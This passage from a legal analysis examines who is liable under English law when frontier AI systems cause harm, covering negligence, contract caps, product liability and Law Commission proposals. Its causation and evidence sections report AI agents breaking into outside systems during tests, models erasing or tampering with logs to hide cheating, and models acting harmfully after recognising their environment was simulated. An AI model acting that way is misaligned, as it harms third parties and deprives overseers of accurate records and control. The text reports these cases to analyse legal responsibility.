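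Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011) may be a better guide, because it concerned ordinary businesses. Workers in knitting factories had lost some of their hearing at noise levels below the limit in an official code of practice. A majority of the UK Supreme Court held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until better knowledge of the risk became widespread in the late 1980s. The trial judge had expected two larger companies, which understood the danger sooner, to act several years earlier than the rest. Frontier AI developers are more like those two companies. They know more about their models than anyone else, so they would have to act on what their own tests had shown without waiting for official guidance.

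Mandagere reports that the UKJT regards industry guidance and expert evidence as a "useful yardstick". A developer's safety plan would be a weaker yardstick than the code in Baker because the developer wrote it. Following the plan would be stronger evidence of care if independent experts had reviewed it and other companies had adopted similar rules.

Ignoring the plan would count against the developer but would not settle the case. Some plans promise more than the law requires, and a court should not punish a company for setting itself a high standard. The developer would still need a better reason for ignoring the plan than wanting to meet a launch date.

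A developer could also follow its plan exactly and still be negligent because the plan itself was inadequate. For example, the plan might cover biological weapons at length but not tell staff when to stop a test after an alert.

### Proving that carelessness caused the break-in

The company must next show that the break-in would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. In Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital (1968), a casualty doctor failed to examine a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The man died, but the hospital was not liable because he would have died even with proper treatment.

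How easily the company can prove causation depends largely on which mistake it alleges. If it alleges that OpenAI should not have resumed testing on 7 July, causation is fairly easy to prove, because agents that were not running could not have broken into anything. Causation is far harder to prove if the company alleges that OpenAI should have trained the model to behave better, because it must then show how a differently trained model would have behaved. The opacity of AI matters much less to the first claim.

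Anthropic has made this part of the claim even easier to prove by saying it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It says only that a more accurate prompt might have changed Claude's behaviour, and that possibility is not enough to prove that the inaccurate prompt caused the incidents.

#### More than one cause

If either Anthropic or Irregular could have prevented a break-in by checking the connection, each company's failure to check was a "but for" cause, and the victim could sue either or both. The "but for" test fails in other cases. Suppose three developers carelessly let their agents flood the Manchester company's server with requests, and each agent sends 60 per cent of the requests the server can handle. Any two agents are enough to crash it, so each developer could say that the crash would have happened without its own agent.

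Mishcon de Reya explains that when several careless parties contribute to a single harm, and no contribution is necessary or sufficient by itself, English courts can ask whether each party materially contributed to the damage. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why this test should not apply to AI.

A different problem would arise if agents from two developers were inside the company's network, one of them deleted its records, and no available science could establish which agent did it. The company would want to sue both developers under the Fairchild exception, which allows a claimant to rely on a material increase in risk. Courts have so far kept the exception to personal injury, though the UKJT thinks the "black box" nature of AI might lead them to approach causation differently.

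#### Missing records

The problem will often be that somebody failed to keep a log. In Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company (2010), an employer should have measured the noise on its ships but never did, and then disputed that the noise had damaged a worker's hearing. The Court of Appeal therefore read the worker's evidence generously and the employer's critically. The UKJT thinks the same approach could apply where a company should have recorded an AI system's inputs but did not.

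Frontier AI developers may have too many records rather than too few. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. It then widened the search to 481 million. A claimant that receives a very large number of transcripts will need its own experts, and probably its own AI, to find the important ones. The court also has to keep the search for relevant documents proportionate to the claim.

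Agents may also interfere with the records. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating. It would be unfair to treat this as if OpenAI had destroyed the evidence itself, but a developer that knows its agents might do this should probably keep a copy of the logs that the agents cannot reach. If it doesn't, a court could apply *Keefe*.

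#### Running the agent again

An AI model can be run through the same events hundreds of times, and the UKJT expects that experts will sometimes be able to fill gaps in the evidence by experiment. Anthropic has already done something similar by restarting its models partway through the incidents and changing the information it gave them. When Claude Opus 4.7 was given clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. A missing warning might therefore have caused the break-in by Opus 4.7 but made no difference to the one by Mythos 5.

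Suppose an expert runs the agent 100 times without a warning and it attacks the Manchester company 60 times. In another 100 runs with the warning, it attacks 20 times. If we assume that the warning never provokes an attack, it would have prevented 40 of the 60 attacks, or 67 per cent, so it probably would have prevented the real one. If attacks had fallen only to 40, the warning would have prevented a third of the original 60, and the claim would fail on the balance of probabilities.

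Courts may not accept such a calculation. In Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011), several Supreme Court justices were wary of deciding what had happened to one person from statistics alone. The experiment would also have to resemble the original events closely. Anthropic is cautious about its own reconstructions because newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The company would also need access to the same model. OpenAI has shut down the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but it has kept copies in restricted storage.

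Another OpenAI experiment found that running models with ChatGPT's instructions and software setup could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That would be strong evidence that those protections would have prevented the intrusion. But OpenAI left them off to measure the models' underlying ability, and the company whose systems were breached would still have to show that this decision was careless.

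#### A victim with weak security

The developer might argue that the victim was partly to blame. Claude got into some of the outside systems by exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Pinsent Masons quotes the UKJT's view that contributory negligence can reduce damages for harm caused by AI but cannot extinguish liability. A court might cut an award by, say, a quarter if the Manchester company had protected its customer database with an obvious password. The argument would be weaker if the agent had used a weakness that no security team could have known about.

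### Which losses count

The company's greatest difficulty may be that its loss is purely financial, rather than the result of damage to its property. In Spartan Steel v Martin (1972), contractors carelessly cut the electricity cable to a factory. The power cut damaged the metal in the furnace and prevented the factory from processing four more batches. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit the factory would have made on it. It refused the £1,767 profit on the other four batches, because that loss did not result from damage to the factory's property.

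A similar line would run through the Manchester company's claim:

| Loss | Likely result in negligence |
|---|---|
| A server that the agent physically damages, and profits lost while the company replaces it | Recoverable |
| Deleted or corrupted records | Uncertain |
| Private code that the agent copies but leaves intact | Usually not recoverable |
| Investigation and extra security after an intrusion that damaged nothing | Usually not recoverable |
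| Sales lost by customers who could not use the company's service | Usually not recoverable |

The main exception to the rule on pure economic loss applies where the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. A developer is unlikely to have assumed responsibility towards a stranger. If the company were a customer of the developer, their contract might cap what it could claim.

Deleted data is harder to classify. In R v Whiteley (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld the criminal damage conviction of a hacker who had altered and deleted files on a network used by universities, because he had changed the magnetic particles on the disks. The Manchester company could argue that deleting its records damaged its drives in the same way. But Whiteley was a criminal case, and a separate Act now deals with hacking. In Your Response v Datateam (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a database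 was not something a person could physically possess, so a contractor could not keep it until the owner paid a bill.

The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against somebody. It leaves the courts to decide which things qualify. Cryptocurrency is more likely to qualify than ordinary records, which someone can copy without taking them from their owner.

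A court could reasonably treat a wiped drive as damaged property, though no settled rule requires it to. The company loses its records whether an agent wipes the drive or overheats it, so it would make little sense to award damages only for overheating. The amount may be modest if the company has good backups. If it has none, the developer would again argue contributory negligence.

On these rules, Hugging Face might have recovered little in England, despite OpenAI's detailed account of what went wrong. Much of the harm was copied information and the work of responding to the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for $100 million in computing resources to help build cyber defences. An English court could not order that as damages for negligence, which compensate the claimant for its own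 loss. The Australian government would have an even weaker claim if it lost only the privacy of some file names, because negligence requires actual damage.

Other claims might fill part of the gap. The company could sue for breach of confidence over its private code, but it would have to show why the developer is liable even though no human at the developer meant to take it. People whose personal information an agent obtained might have claims under data protection law, which the UKJT statement does not cover.

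### Rylands v Fletcher

In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and the water burst through old mine shafts and flooded his neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held him liable for the escape although he had not been careless himself. If the same rule covered an AI agent that escaped from a test, the Manchester company would not have to prove negligence.

The rule in Rylands v Fletcher does not help the company. In Transco v Stockport (2003), the House of Lords confirmed that the rule protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury. It also limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of the defendant's own land. A hacking agent may be dangerous enough, but it sends instructions through a network and harms data on a server. Nothing comparable to the water in Rylands leaves the developer's premises, and the company's land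 is undamaged.

Judges are unlikely to extend the rule in Rylands v Fletcher. In Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather (1994), solvent from a tannery had polluted a water company's borehole. The House of Lords refused to impose liability for damage that nobody could have foreseen, and thought Parliament was better placed to create strict liability for especially hazardous activities.

### Which country's law applies

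Many frontier AI developers are American, so a court would also have to decide which country's law governs the claim. The UK kept the European Union's Rome II rules after Brexit. These generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, even if the careless act took place elsewhere, and disregard indirect consequences in other countries. If the hacked company's servers were in Manchester, English law would generally apply. If the company rented servers in Frankfurt, the developer could argue that the damage occurred in Germany and that the company suffered only indirect financial effects in Britain. A court can choose another country's law if the claim is manifestly more closely connected with it, but the location of the developer's headquarters would not normally be enough. The governing law also determines whether the company can recover pure economic loss, which could be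 a large sum.

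## A business customer suffers a loss larger than its contract allows

The Manchester company had no contract with the developer, so it could recover little of its purely financial loss. A paying customer can claim damages for breach of contract, including lost profit if, when the parties made their agreement, that loss was a reasonably likely result of such a breach. But the customer has usually accepted the developer's own terms, which limit how much it can claim.

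Suppose a British software company sells supermarkets an application that orders their stock. The application runs on a frontier model, and the company pays the model's developer £2 million a year. The developer releases a faulty update that an ordinary test would have caught, and for several days the application orders far too much fresh food and almost nothing else. The supermarkets lose £250 million. The software company spends £20 million on repairs and loses £30 million in profit when customers leave. If it has to compensate the supermarkets in full, its total loss is £300 million, or 150 times its annual payment to the developer.

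### What developers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a British customer contracts with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, which supplies the service "as is". Anthropic does not promise that the model's outputs are accurate, and the customer must decide whether they suit its purpose. Anthropic excludes liability for lost profits, revenue and data, and caps any other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent.

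OpenAI promises a little more in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, warranting that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". However, documentation is unlikely to promise that a model will order the right quantity of goods. The cap is again 12 months' fees, but it does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. *OpenAI Business Terms*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows that the version dated 1 January 2026 kept the cap, the exclusion of consequential loss and compulsory arbitration.

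Businesses can use Google's models through Google Cloud, whose terms set the same cap and also exclude lost profits (Google Cloud, 2025). Californian law governs the terms. Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* change the governing law for customers in several other countries, but not for those in the UK.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | Service matches its documentation | No general warranty |
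| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud, infringing the customer's intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer must cover | Claims about its data or prohibited uses | Claims about its application, its content or prohibited uses | Claims about its application, its data or prohibited uses |
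| Law and forum for a UK customer | Irish law, arbitration in Dublin | Irish law, arbitration remotely or in San Francisco | Californian law and courts |

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability. All three developers indemnify customers against claims that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property, but not against claims that it injured somebody or lost them money. Customers indemnify the developer in return, without a cap. Under the OpenAI and Google Cloud terms, if the supermarkets sued the developer over the ordering application, the developer could ask the software company to pay. English courts are reluctant to read an indemnity as covering the protected party's own negligence unless the wording is clear, but English law does not govern these contracts.

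OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf, and for supervising those agents in proportion to the possible consequences. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has criticised developers for passing liability on to their customers.

### Whether a model is a service or goods

If English law did govern the contract, it would add terms to it. Under the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, a business that supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill, so the customer has to prove that the supplier was careless, much as in a negligence claim. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, goods sold by a business must be of satisfactory quality and reasonably fit for any purpose the buyer has made known, and a seller of faulty goods is in breach even if it took all possible care.

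The software company would therefore like the model to count as goods. In St Albans v International Computers Ltd (1996), ICL supplied a council with software for administering the poll tax. The software overstated the local population by 2,966, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. One of the judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, thought that a disk containing a program was goods but the program alone was not. ICL's employee had installed the program and taken the disk away, so the council had received no goods. The judge would still have implied a term that the program be reasonably fit for its purpose, but a court would not imply such a term into a contract that expressly excluded it.

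Software Incubator v Computer Associates reopened the question of whether software supplied electronically counts as goods. An agent who sold such software claimed compensation under regulations that protected only agents who sold goods. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held that the software was not goods. The European Court of Justice disagreed in 2021, at least where the customer pays for a permanent licence. That ruling concerned the rules on agents, so it does not settle what "goods" means in the Sale of Goods Act.

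A hosted model is very different from both cases. The software company never receives a copy of the model and loses access when it stops paying, so a court would almost certainly treat the contract as one for services. The company would then have to prove that the developer was careless, and a developer that had tested the update properly would have a good defence even without relying on the cap. If the company wants protection against faults that careful testing would miss, it has to negotiate a warranty.

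Consumers have stronger rights, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set separate terms for them. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content, which includes software, to be of satisfactory quality, and the trader cannot contract out of that duty. If a chatbot subscription counts as a service instead, the trader must use reasonable care and skill and cannot cap its liability below the price. The Act's controls on unfair terms apply even if the contract chooses foreign law, as long as it has a close connection with the UK. The software company does not have these rights because it is not a consumer, even if it is small and accepted the terms without reading them.

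### When a cap is unreasonable

Businesses must rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 to challenge a limit on liability. Enyo Law reports that the UKJT expects the usual limits on freedom of contract to apply to AI. Under the 1977 Act, a business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Negligence includes a breach of the common law duty to take reasonable care. A business can limit its liability for other loss caused by negligence only if the clause is reasonable. The reasonableness test also applies to other breaches of contract if the customer dealt on the supplier's written standard terms.

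The supplier must prove that the clause was reasonable. Courts consider what the parties knew or should have had in mind when they made the contract, so a cap does not become unreasonable just because the loss is very large. They also consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the customer could have bought elsewhere on better terms. If the clause sets a maximum sum, they consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured itself.

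ICL had capped its liability to St Albans at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance and the council had little choice of supplier. The Court of Appeal agreed but reduced the damages because the council could recover some of the money from taxpayers.

In two later cases, however, the Court of Appeal upheld the supplier's terms. In Watford Electronics v Sanderson (2001), a mail-order company claimed about £5.5 million over an unsatisfactory computer system, but the supplier had limited its liability to the price, roughly £100,000. The court upheld the limit because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract on equal terms. In Goodlife Foods v Hall Fire Protection (2018), Goodlife lost £6.6 million in a factory fire after buying a fire suppression system for £7,490. The supplier had excluded nearly all liability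 but had offered to accept more liability for a higher price. The court upheld the exclusion, partly because Goodlife was better placed to insure its factory.

Under these cases, the software company could point out that the developer is rich and rival developers offer nearly the same cap. The developer would reply that a business spending £2 million a year can take legal advice and buy insurance. It could also argue that one faulty update might harm all its customers at once. A thousand losses of £300 million would total £300 billion, which no insurer would cover. This last argument is strong and makes unlimited liability seem unrealistic, but it does not show that one year's fees is the right limit. A court might be less willing to uphold the cap against a start-up that had no chance to negotiate, but a company of this size would probably lose.

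### How the 1977 Act drops out

The software company may never get to argue about reasonableness, because the Act has exceptions for international contracts.

Section 26 of the Act exempts international supply contracts. SCL's *Beyond UCTA's Embrace* (2008) lists three conditions for the exemption, the first being that the contract must sell goods or transfer their possession or ownership. A contract for access to a hosted model does neither, so the exemption should not apply. But if the customer successfully argued that software was goods, it might gain the stricter promise about quality and lose the Act's protection against the liability cap.

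Section 27 is a bigger obstacle. Under section 27(1), the Act's main controls on exclusion clauses do not apply if UK law governs the contract only because the parties chose it. If the company persuaded Anthropic to replace Irish law with English law, the reasonableness test would still not apply, because Anthropic's subsidiary is Irish and, without a choice, the law of the service provider's country would normally govern the contract. Parliament included this exception so that foreign businesses could choose English law without accepting the Act's restrictions.

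If the company leaves Irish law in place, the 1977 Act generally does not apply, because it is not part of Irish law. However, the Act overrides a choice of foreign law that a supplier imposed wholly or mainly to evade it. Anthropic could answer that an Irish company has an obvious reason to use Irish law and that it does so with customers across Europe. OpenAI's choice of Irish law is odder, because its British customers contract with an American company. But OpenAI also uses Irish law across Europe, and an arbitrator in San Francisco might not apply a British rule against evasion.

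A 1980 Irish statute implies a duty of skill and care into service contracts, but businesses can exclude it by an express term. Irish law also has no general reasonableness test for liability caps between businesses. Californian law is fairly permissive about caps too, although the California Supreme Court held in New England Country Foods v VanLaw (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

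The company might do better to buy the model from a British reseller. English law would then normally govern the contract even if the parties had not chosen it, and the 1977 Act would apply. The reseller would want to charge a high price for that risk or cap its own liability, because its contract with the developer would still be on the developer's terms.

### Who bears the £300 million

The company's contracts with the supermarkets are almost certainly subject to the 1977 Act, since both sides are British and would normally use English law. Suppose the company has limited its liability to each supermarket to one year's fees, or £25 million in total. The company would have to prove that these limits were reasonable, even though it could not make the developer do the same.

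Blaming the developer probably would not help the company either. In Stewart v Reavell's Garage (1952), a garage was liable to a car's owner for a specialist's faulty brake repair, even though the garage had chosen the specialist sensibly. The company could argue that it had only bought a tool, as a garage buys a spanner, but a court might well decide that the model did much of the work the supermarkets had paid for.

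The table assumes that the company proves the developer's breach, and that the exclusion of lost profits stands or falls with the cap.

| Developer's cap | Company's caps | Developer bears | Company bears | Supermarkets bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Hold | £2 million | £73 million | £225 million |
| Holds | Fail | £2 million | £298 million | Nothing |
| Fails | Hold | £75 million | Nothing | £225 million |
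| Fails | Fail | £300 million | Nothing | Nothing |

A court or arbitrator could also reject the cap but uphold the exclusion of lost profits, which would reduce the developer's liability by £30 million in the last two rows. The developer might argue that the company's payments to the supermarkets were also "consequential" loss. But English courts have traditionally confined that word to unusual losses, and it is not unusual for a software company to have to compensate its clients.

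If the developer's cap holds and the company's caps fail, the company will probably become insolvent long before it pays £250 million. The Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 would let the supermarkets claim directly from the company's insurer, but only up to the limit of the policy. The supermarkets would struggle to sue the developer because they have no contract with it and their loss is largely financial. Most of the loss would stay with the supermarkets in both cases, and the developer would pay no more than a year's fees.

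OpenAI's exception for gross negligence could change the result. In a 2012 dispute over the European Computer Driving Licence, the Irish Supreme Court accepted that the term means missing the standard of care by a significant margin. If OpenAI had supplied the model and its engineers had merely misread a test result, the customer would recover £2 million. If managers had known that the update was dangerous and cancelled the test required by the safety plan, the customer could claim the full £300 million. A large customer that cannot negotiate a higher cap might therefore ask for this exception, which adds very little liability for a careful developer.

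### Injured strangers

In the earlier example, a water company's AI agent overdosed the supply and seriously injured 150 people. If the company pays the frontier AI developer £2 million a year under the same kind of contract, the cap does not affect the injured people's claims. Under the rule of privity, a contract cannot impose burdens on anyone who did not agree to it. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows outsiders to enforce some terms made for their benefit, but it does not allow two companies to take away an outsider's right to sue.

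Accepting a risk in one contract can occasionally defeat a claim against someone outside that contract. In Norwich City Council v Harvey (1989), a subcontractor's employee set fire to a swimming pool while working on its roof. The council had agreed with the main contractor to bear the risk of fire, and the Court of Appeal held that the subcontractor owed the council no duty of care. A developer might use this case against the supermarkets if they had accepted the risk of model errors in their contracts with the software company, but not against people who had only drunk the water.

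The injured people can sue the water company, the developer or both, if they can prove that whichever they sue was at fault. They will often prefer to sue the deployer, here the water company, because it is British, easy to identify and closer to the accident. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UKJT's example of an NHS trust that is liable to a patient for a defect in an AI diagnostic tool. The trust could try to recover some of the money from the tool's developer.

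The deployer would claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which allows a party liable for somebody's damage to recover a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. The court decides what share is just and equitable, considering each party's responsibility, and can order anything from nothing to a full indemnity. The deployer normally has two years from the judgment or settlement to bring the claim.

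A deployer can recover a contribution from the developer only if the developer is also liable to the injured person. If the water company pays the 150 people but the developer took reasonable care, or owed them no duty, the water company gets no contribution. A statute that gave developers immunity from victims' claims could therefore leave deployers to pay the developers' share.

Suppose both companies were careless, the damages come to £30 million, and the court considers the developer 60 per cent responsible. The water company pays the victims and claims £18 million from the developer. The 1978 Act preserves express contract terms that regulate or exclude contribution. The developer would therefore argue that the cap reduces its share to £2 million and leaves the water company with £28 million.

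That argument depends on the wording. Anthropic limits liability for "any damages arising out of or related to these Terms", whatever the form of action. OpenAI limits each party's total liability "under the Agreement". A deployer could reply that a contribution is not damages, and that the developer owes it under statute rather than the agreement. This reply is stronger against OpenAI's wording than against Anthropic's, but both wordings are open to dispute.

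OpenAI might also rely on the water company's indemnity. If the victims sued OpenAI first, it could ask the water company to cover the whole £30 million because the claim related to the water company's application. The water company would argue that the indemnity was never meant to cover OpenAI's own carelessness. If that argument failed, the water company would pay the full £30 million for an accident for which it was only 40 per cent responsible.

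## The Consumer Protection Act 1987 and the Law Commission's 2026 proposals

The 150 people injured by the overdosed water might not have to prove that anyone was careless. Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product liable for injuries the defect causes, even if the producer was not at fault. Tap water is probably a product, so they could claim against the water company without examining how it supervised its AI agent. It is much less certain that they could use the Act against the frontier AI developer.

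Parliament passed the Act to implement a 1985 European directive. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe disabilities in thousands of babies, had added to the pressure for reform because families struggled to prove negligence. The Act covers England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has very similar legislation.

### Who pays, and for what

Claimants have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect wholly or partly caused their damage, but they need not have bought the product. Oxford University Press's *Claiming under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987* lists the possible defendants as manufacturers and other producers, companies that put their own brand on a product, importers and some suppliers. If more than one is liable for the same damage, the Act makes their liability joint and several, so someone injured by an American robot could sue the British importer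 for the full amount and leave the importer to pursue the manufacturer.

The Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property worth more than £275. The legal directory Legal 500 notes that damages have no upper limit, but that claimants cannot recover punitive damages or compensation for business property or the defective product itself. They cannot recover pure economic loss either. A producer cannot limit its liability under the Act by contract, so a cap of 12 months' fees would not reduce an injured customer's claim.

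The right to sue expires ten years after the producer supplied the product, even if the injury has not yet appeared. This deadline, called the long-stop, is harder to apply to a product whose software changes every month than to a kettle.

A producer must prove any defence it relies on. The defences include that it never supplied the product, that the defect did not exist at the time of supply, and that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. The maker of a component is not liable if the fault lay wholly in the design of the finished product. The development risks defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but taking reasonable care is not a defence.

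### Cars, toys and hosted models

The Act defines a product as any goods or electricity, including components of other products. Lawyers usually take "goods" to mean physical things. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law UKJT considers liability for AI harm* explains that the Act applies to an AI system incorporated into a tangible product, even a CD-ROM, but that the status of "pure software" is a question for the Law Commission. The 1985 directive created the same difficulty across Europe, and *Development risks defence in the digital age* says the problems of fitting software into the directive's definition are well known.

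A hosted model is probably outside the Act, because the developer supplies no physical object. A developer could also cite VI v Krone (2021), in which an Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The European Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service unrelated to the printed paper as an object. A chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of medicine would be in a similar position, although English courts do not have to follow the decision because it came after Brexit.

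Suppose a toymaker builds a frontier model into a talking doll, and the doll persuades a child to swallow a battery. The doll is a product, so the toymaker is liable if it was defective. If the doll relied on a hosted model, the toymaker might argue that the doll worked properly and the fault was in an online service. A court would probably reject that argument, because a talking doll's safety depends on what it says.

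Putting a model into a physical product makes it much easier for the victim to obtain compensation, but the frontier AI developer may still not be liable under the Act. The maker of a component is liable only if the component is itself a product, and a model that the toymaker downloaded or accessed online may not be. The toymaker would then have to recover its money from the developer under a contract that probably contains a low cap on liability, or show that the developer had been negligent towards the child.

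### How courts judge defect

Under the Act, a product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". A court considers all the circumstances, including the marketing, the warnings, what people might reasonably be expected to do with the product and when the producer supplied it. A later, safer version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, which helps developers that release a new model every few months.

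A v National Blood Authority (2001) concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for much of the period in question no test could identify which blood it was. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect it to be free of infection. He refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the risk, because that would have reintroduced fault into a law designed to remove it.

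Later judges have been more sympathetic to producers. In Wilkes v DePuy (2016), a steel part of an artificial hip broke three years after a surgeon implanted it. Mr Justice Hickinbottom found no defect, holding that no medical product can be completely safe, and that a court can weigh a product's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was practicable. In Gee v DePuy (2018), more than 300 people complained that metal hips had shed debris that damaged the surrounding tissue. They lost because they could not prove that these hips were significantly more likely than the alternatives to need replacing within ten years.

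Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* explains that the test is objective, and that courts assess the safety people were entitled to expect at the time of supply, without hindsight. In *Gee*, however, the judge was willing to use later evidence to decide how safe the hip implants had been. If researchers discovered a dangerous behaviour a year after a model's release, claimants could use the discovery to show how safe the model had been when it was released.

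In the Law Commission's household robot example, the infant's claim in negligence would fail if the companies had taken all reasonable precautions. A claim under the Act could depend on which of these approaches the court followed. The infant's lawyers would cite the blood case and argue that parents are entitled to expect a cleaning robot not to injure a child. The manufacturer would cite Wilkes and argue that nobody can expect perfection, and that its robot was safer than any comparable machine. The infant's argument seems stronger, because a cleaning robot lacks the medical benefits that persuade people to accept the risks of surgery. However, recent decisions make the result less certain than readers might expect from the term "strict liability".

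#### Software that behaves

The comparison in Gee depended on how often hips failed. A similar comparison would be harder for a general-purpose model, which may be safer than its rivals when giving medical advice but more dangerous when controlling machinery. The abstract of *New Defects*, by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, raises a related objection, that products containing AI exhibit "behavior", whereas the usual test of defect assumes static conditions (Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). The law can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, but not products.

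A court could ask how a careful person would have behaved in the AI system's place. This test would be simple to apply to a driving system. But it would often make AI products look better than they should, because a system can meet human standards on most tasks and still make mistakes that no human would make. The test would also move the law closer to negligence.

#### Compliance with standards

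Compliance gives a producer a complete defence only if a legal requirement made the defect unavoidable. Compliance with other standards is evidence about the safety people were entitled to expect. In Wilkes, the judge thought such evidence could carry considerable weight where a regulator had set the standard or approved the product.

A developer's own safety plan would again carry less weight, and could even help the claimant if the developer had promised a level of safety that the model did not reach. Warnings might lower users' expectations, but bystanders have usually not read them. Following a good plan would not protect a developer from liability for a defective product unless one of the Act's defences applied.

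### The development risks defence

The producer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of supply would not have allowed a producer of similar products to discover the defect. Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended on whether the state of knowledge made discovery possible, while under the Act it depended on what a producer of such products "might be expected" to discover. The European Commission argued that the Act's wording turned strict liability into ordinary negligence.

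In Commission v United Kingdom (C-300/95, 1997), the European Court of Justice rejected the Commission's complaint because UK courts could interpret the Act consistently with the directive, and the Commission had found no case in which they had done otherwise. But the court interpreted the defence narrowly. It judges a producer against the most advanced knowledge in the world, regardless of usual industry practice or what the producer itself knew, as long as that knowledge was accessible. Advocate General Tesauro gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European producer could not be expected to find. A warning that a researcher had posted online before a model's release would almost certainly be accessible.

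The blood authority argued under this defence that nobody could have found the infection in a particular bag. Mr Justice Burton rejected the argument, holding that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if no test can detect which items are affected.

| Facts | Defence of reasonable care | Development risks defence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knew of the risk but could not remove it, and releasing the model was still reasonable | Succeeds | Fails |
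| An obscure but accessible paper described the defect, and a reasonable developer would have missed it | Succeeds | Probably fails |
| The developer carelessly ran no tests, but no known test could have revealed the defect | Probably fails | Succeeds |

As the last row shows, the development risks defence can protect a careless company, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than on what the defendant did, which is the basis of a reasonable care defence. A safety plan is therefore of little direct use in the development risks defence, although the tests it requires may help to show what was discoverable.

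For AI, much would depend on how precisely a court described the defect. Developers know that users can sometimes prompt models to bypass their safeguards, and that models sometimes act in ways nobody intended. The blood case suggests that the defence would fail if the defect in the household robot were its tendency to act unpredictably. The manufacturer would have a much better chance if the defect were the particular, still unexplained flaw that made the robot injure the infant. The broader description seems more consistent with the blood case, and it would let frontier AI developers call few defects undiscoverable. But developers that publicise such risks may lower the safety people are entitled to expect, which would make a defect harder to prove.

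### What the Law Commission proposes

The Law Commission announced the scope of its review in December 2025. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) cover whether the definition of a product should include intangible software. According to Freshfields, they also identify the opacity of AI, "even to experts or AI developers", as a possible obstacle to proving a defect. They list the promotion of innovation as a consideration.

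The consultation paper followed on 8 October 2026, and the Law Commission's project page, *Product liability*, summarises its provisional proposals. The most important for frontier AI developers is to define AI systems and other software as products, whether built into a physical object or supplied digitally. A product would count as supplied however it was delivered, "including by download or other digital means". This seems wide enough to include a hosted model, even though the customer never receives a copy.

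The frontier AI developer in the water example would then probably be the producer of a component. It could still escape liability by showing that the defect lay wholly in the design of the water company's system, perhaps because the system had no independent limit on chemical dosing, but everyone in that example accepts that the model was at fault. The Law Commission also proposes to clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product, which could affect companies that fine-tune a frontier model and developers that release open weights.

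#### Help with proof

Under the present law, claimants do not always have to explain a defect. *Proposed EU directive on liability for defective products* (Popat and Mallet, 2022) gives the example of a faulty electric heater that causes a house fire. The injured consumer can claim without identifying what was wrong with the heater. But the Law Commission thinks claimants may face significant difficulties in complex technical cases, and proposes two measures for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain.

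One proposal is a rebuttable presumption of defect, which could help the infant's lawyers if they could not explain why the robot had behaved as it did. The manufacturer would then lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. The development risks defence would remain available.

The other is a risk-sharing mechanism, which could lead to partial damages. Suppose full damages for the infant's injury would be £1 million, and the court finds a 40 per cent chance that a defect caused it. Under the ordinary rule, the infant receives nothing. If the mechanism awarded damages in proportion to that chance, the infant would receive £400,000. Proportionate awards could also reduce damages for claimants whose chance of causation was above 50 per cent, unless Parliament confined the mechanism to claimants who would otherwise receive nothing.

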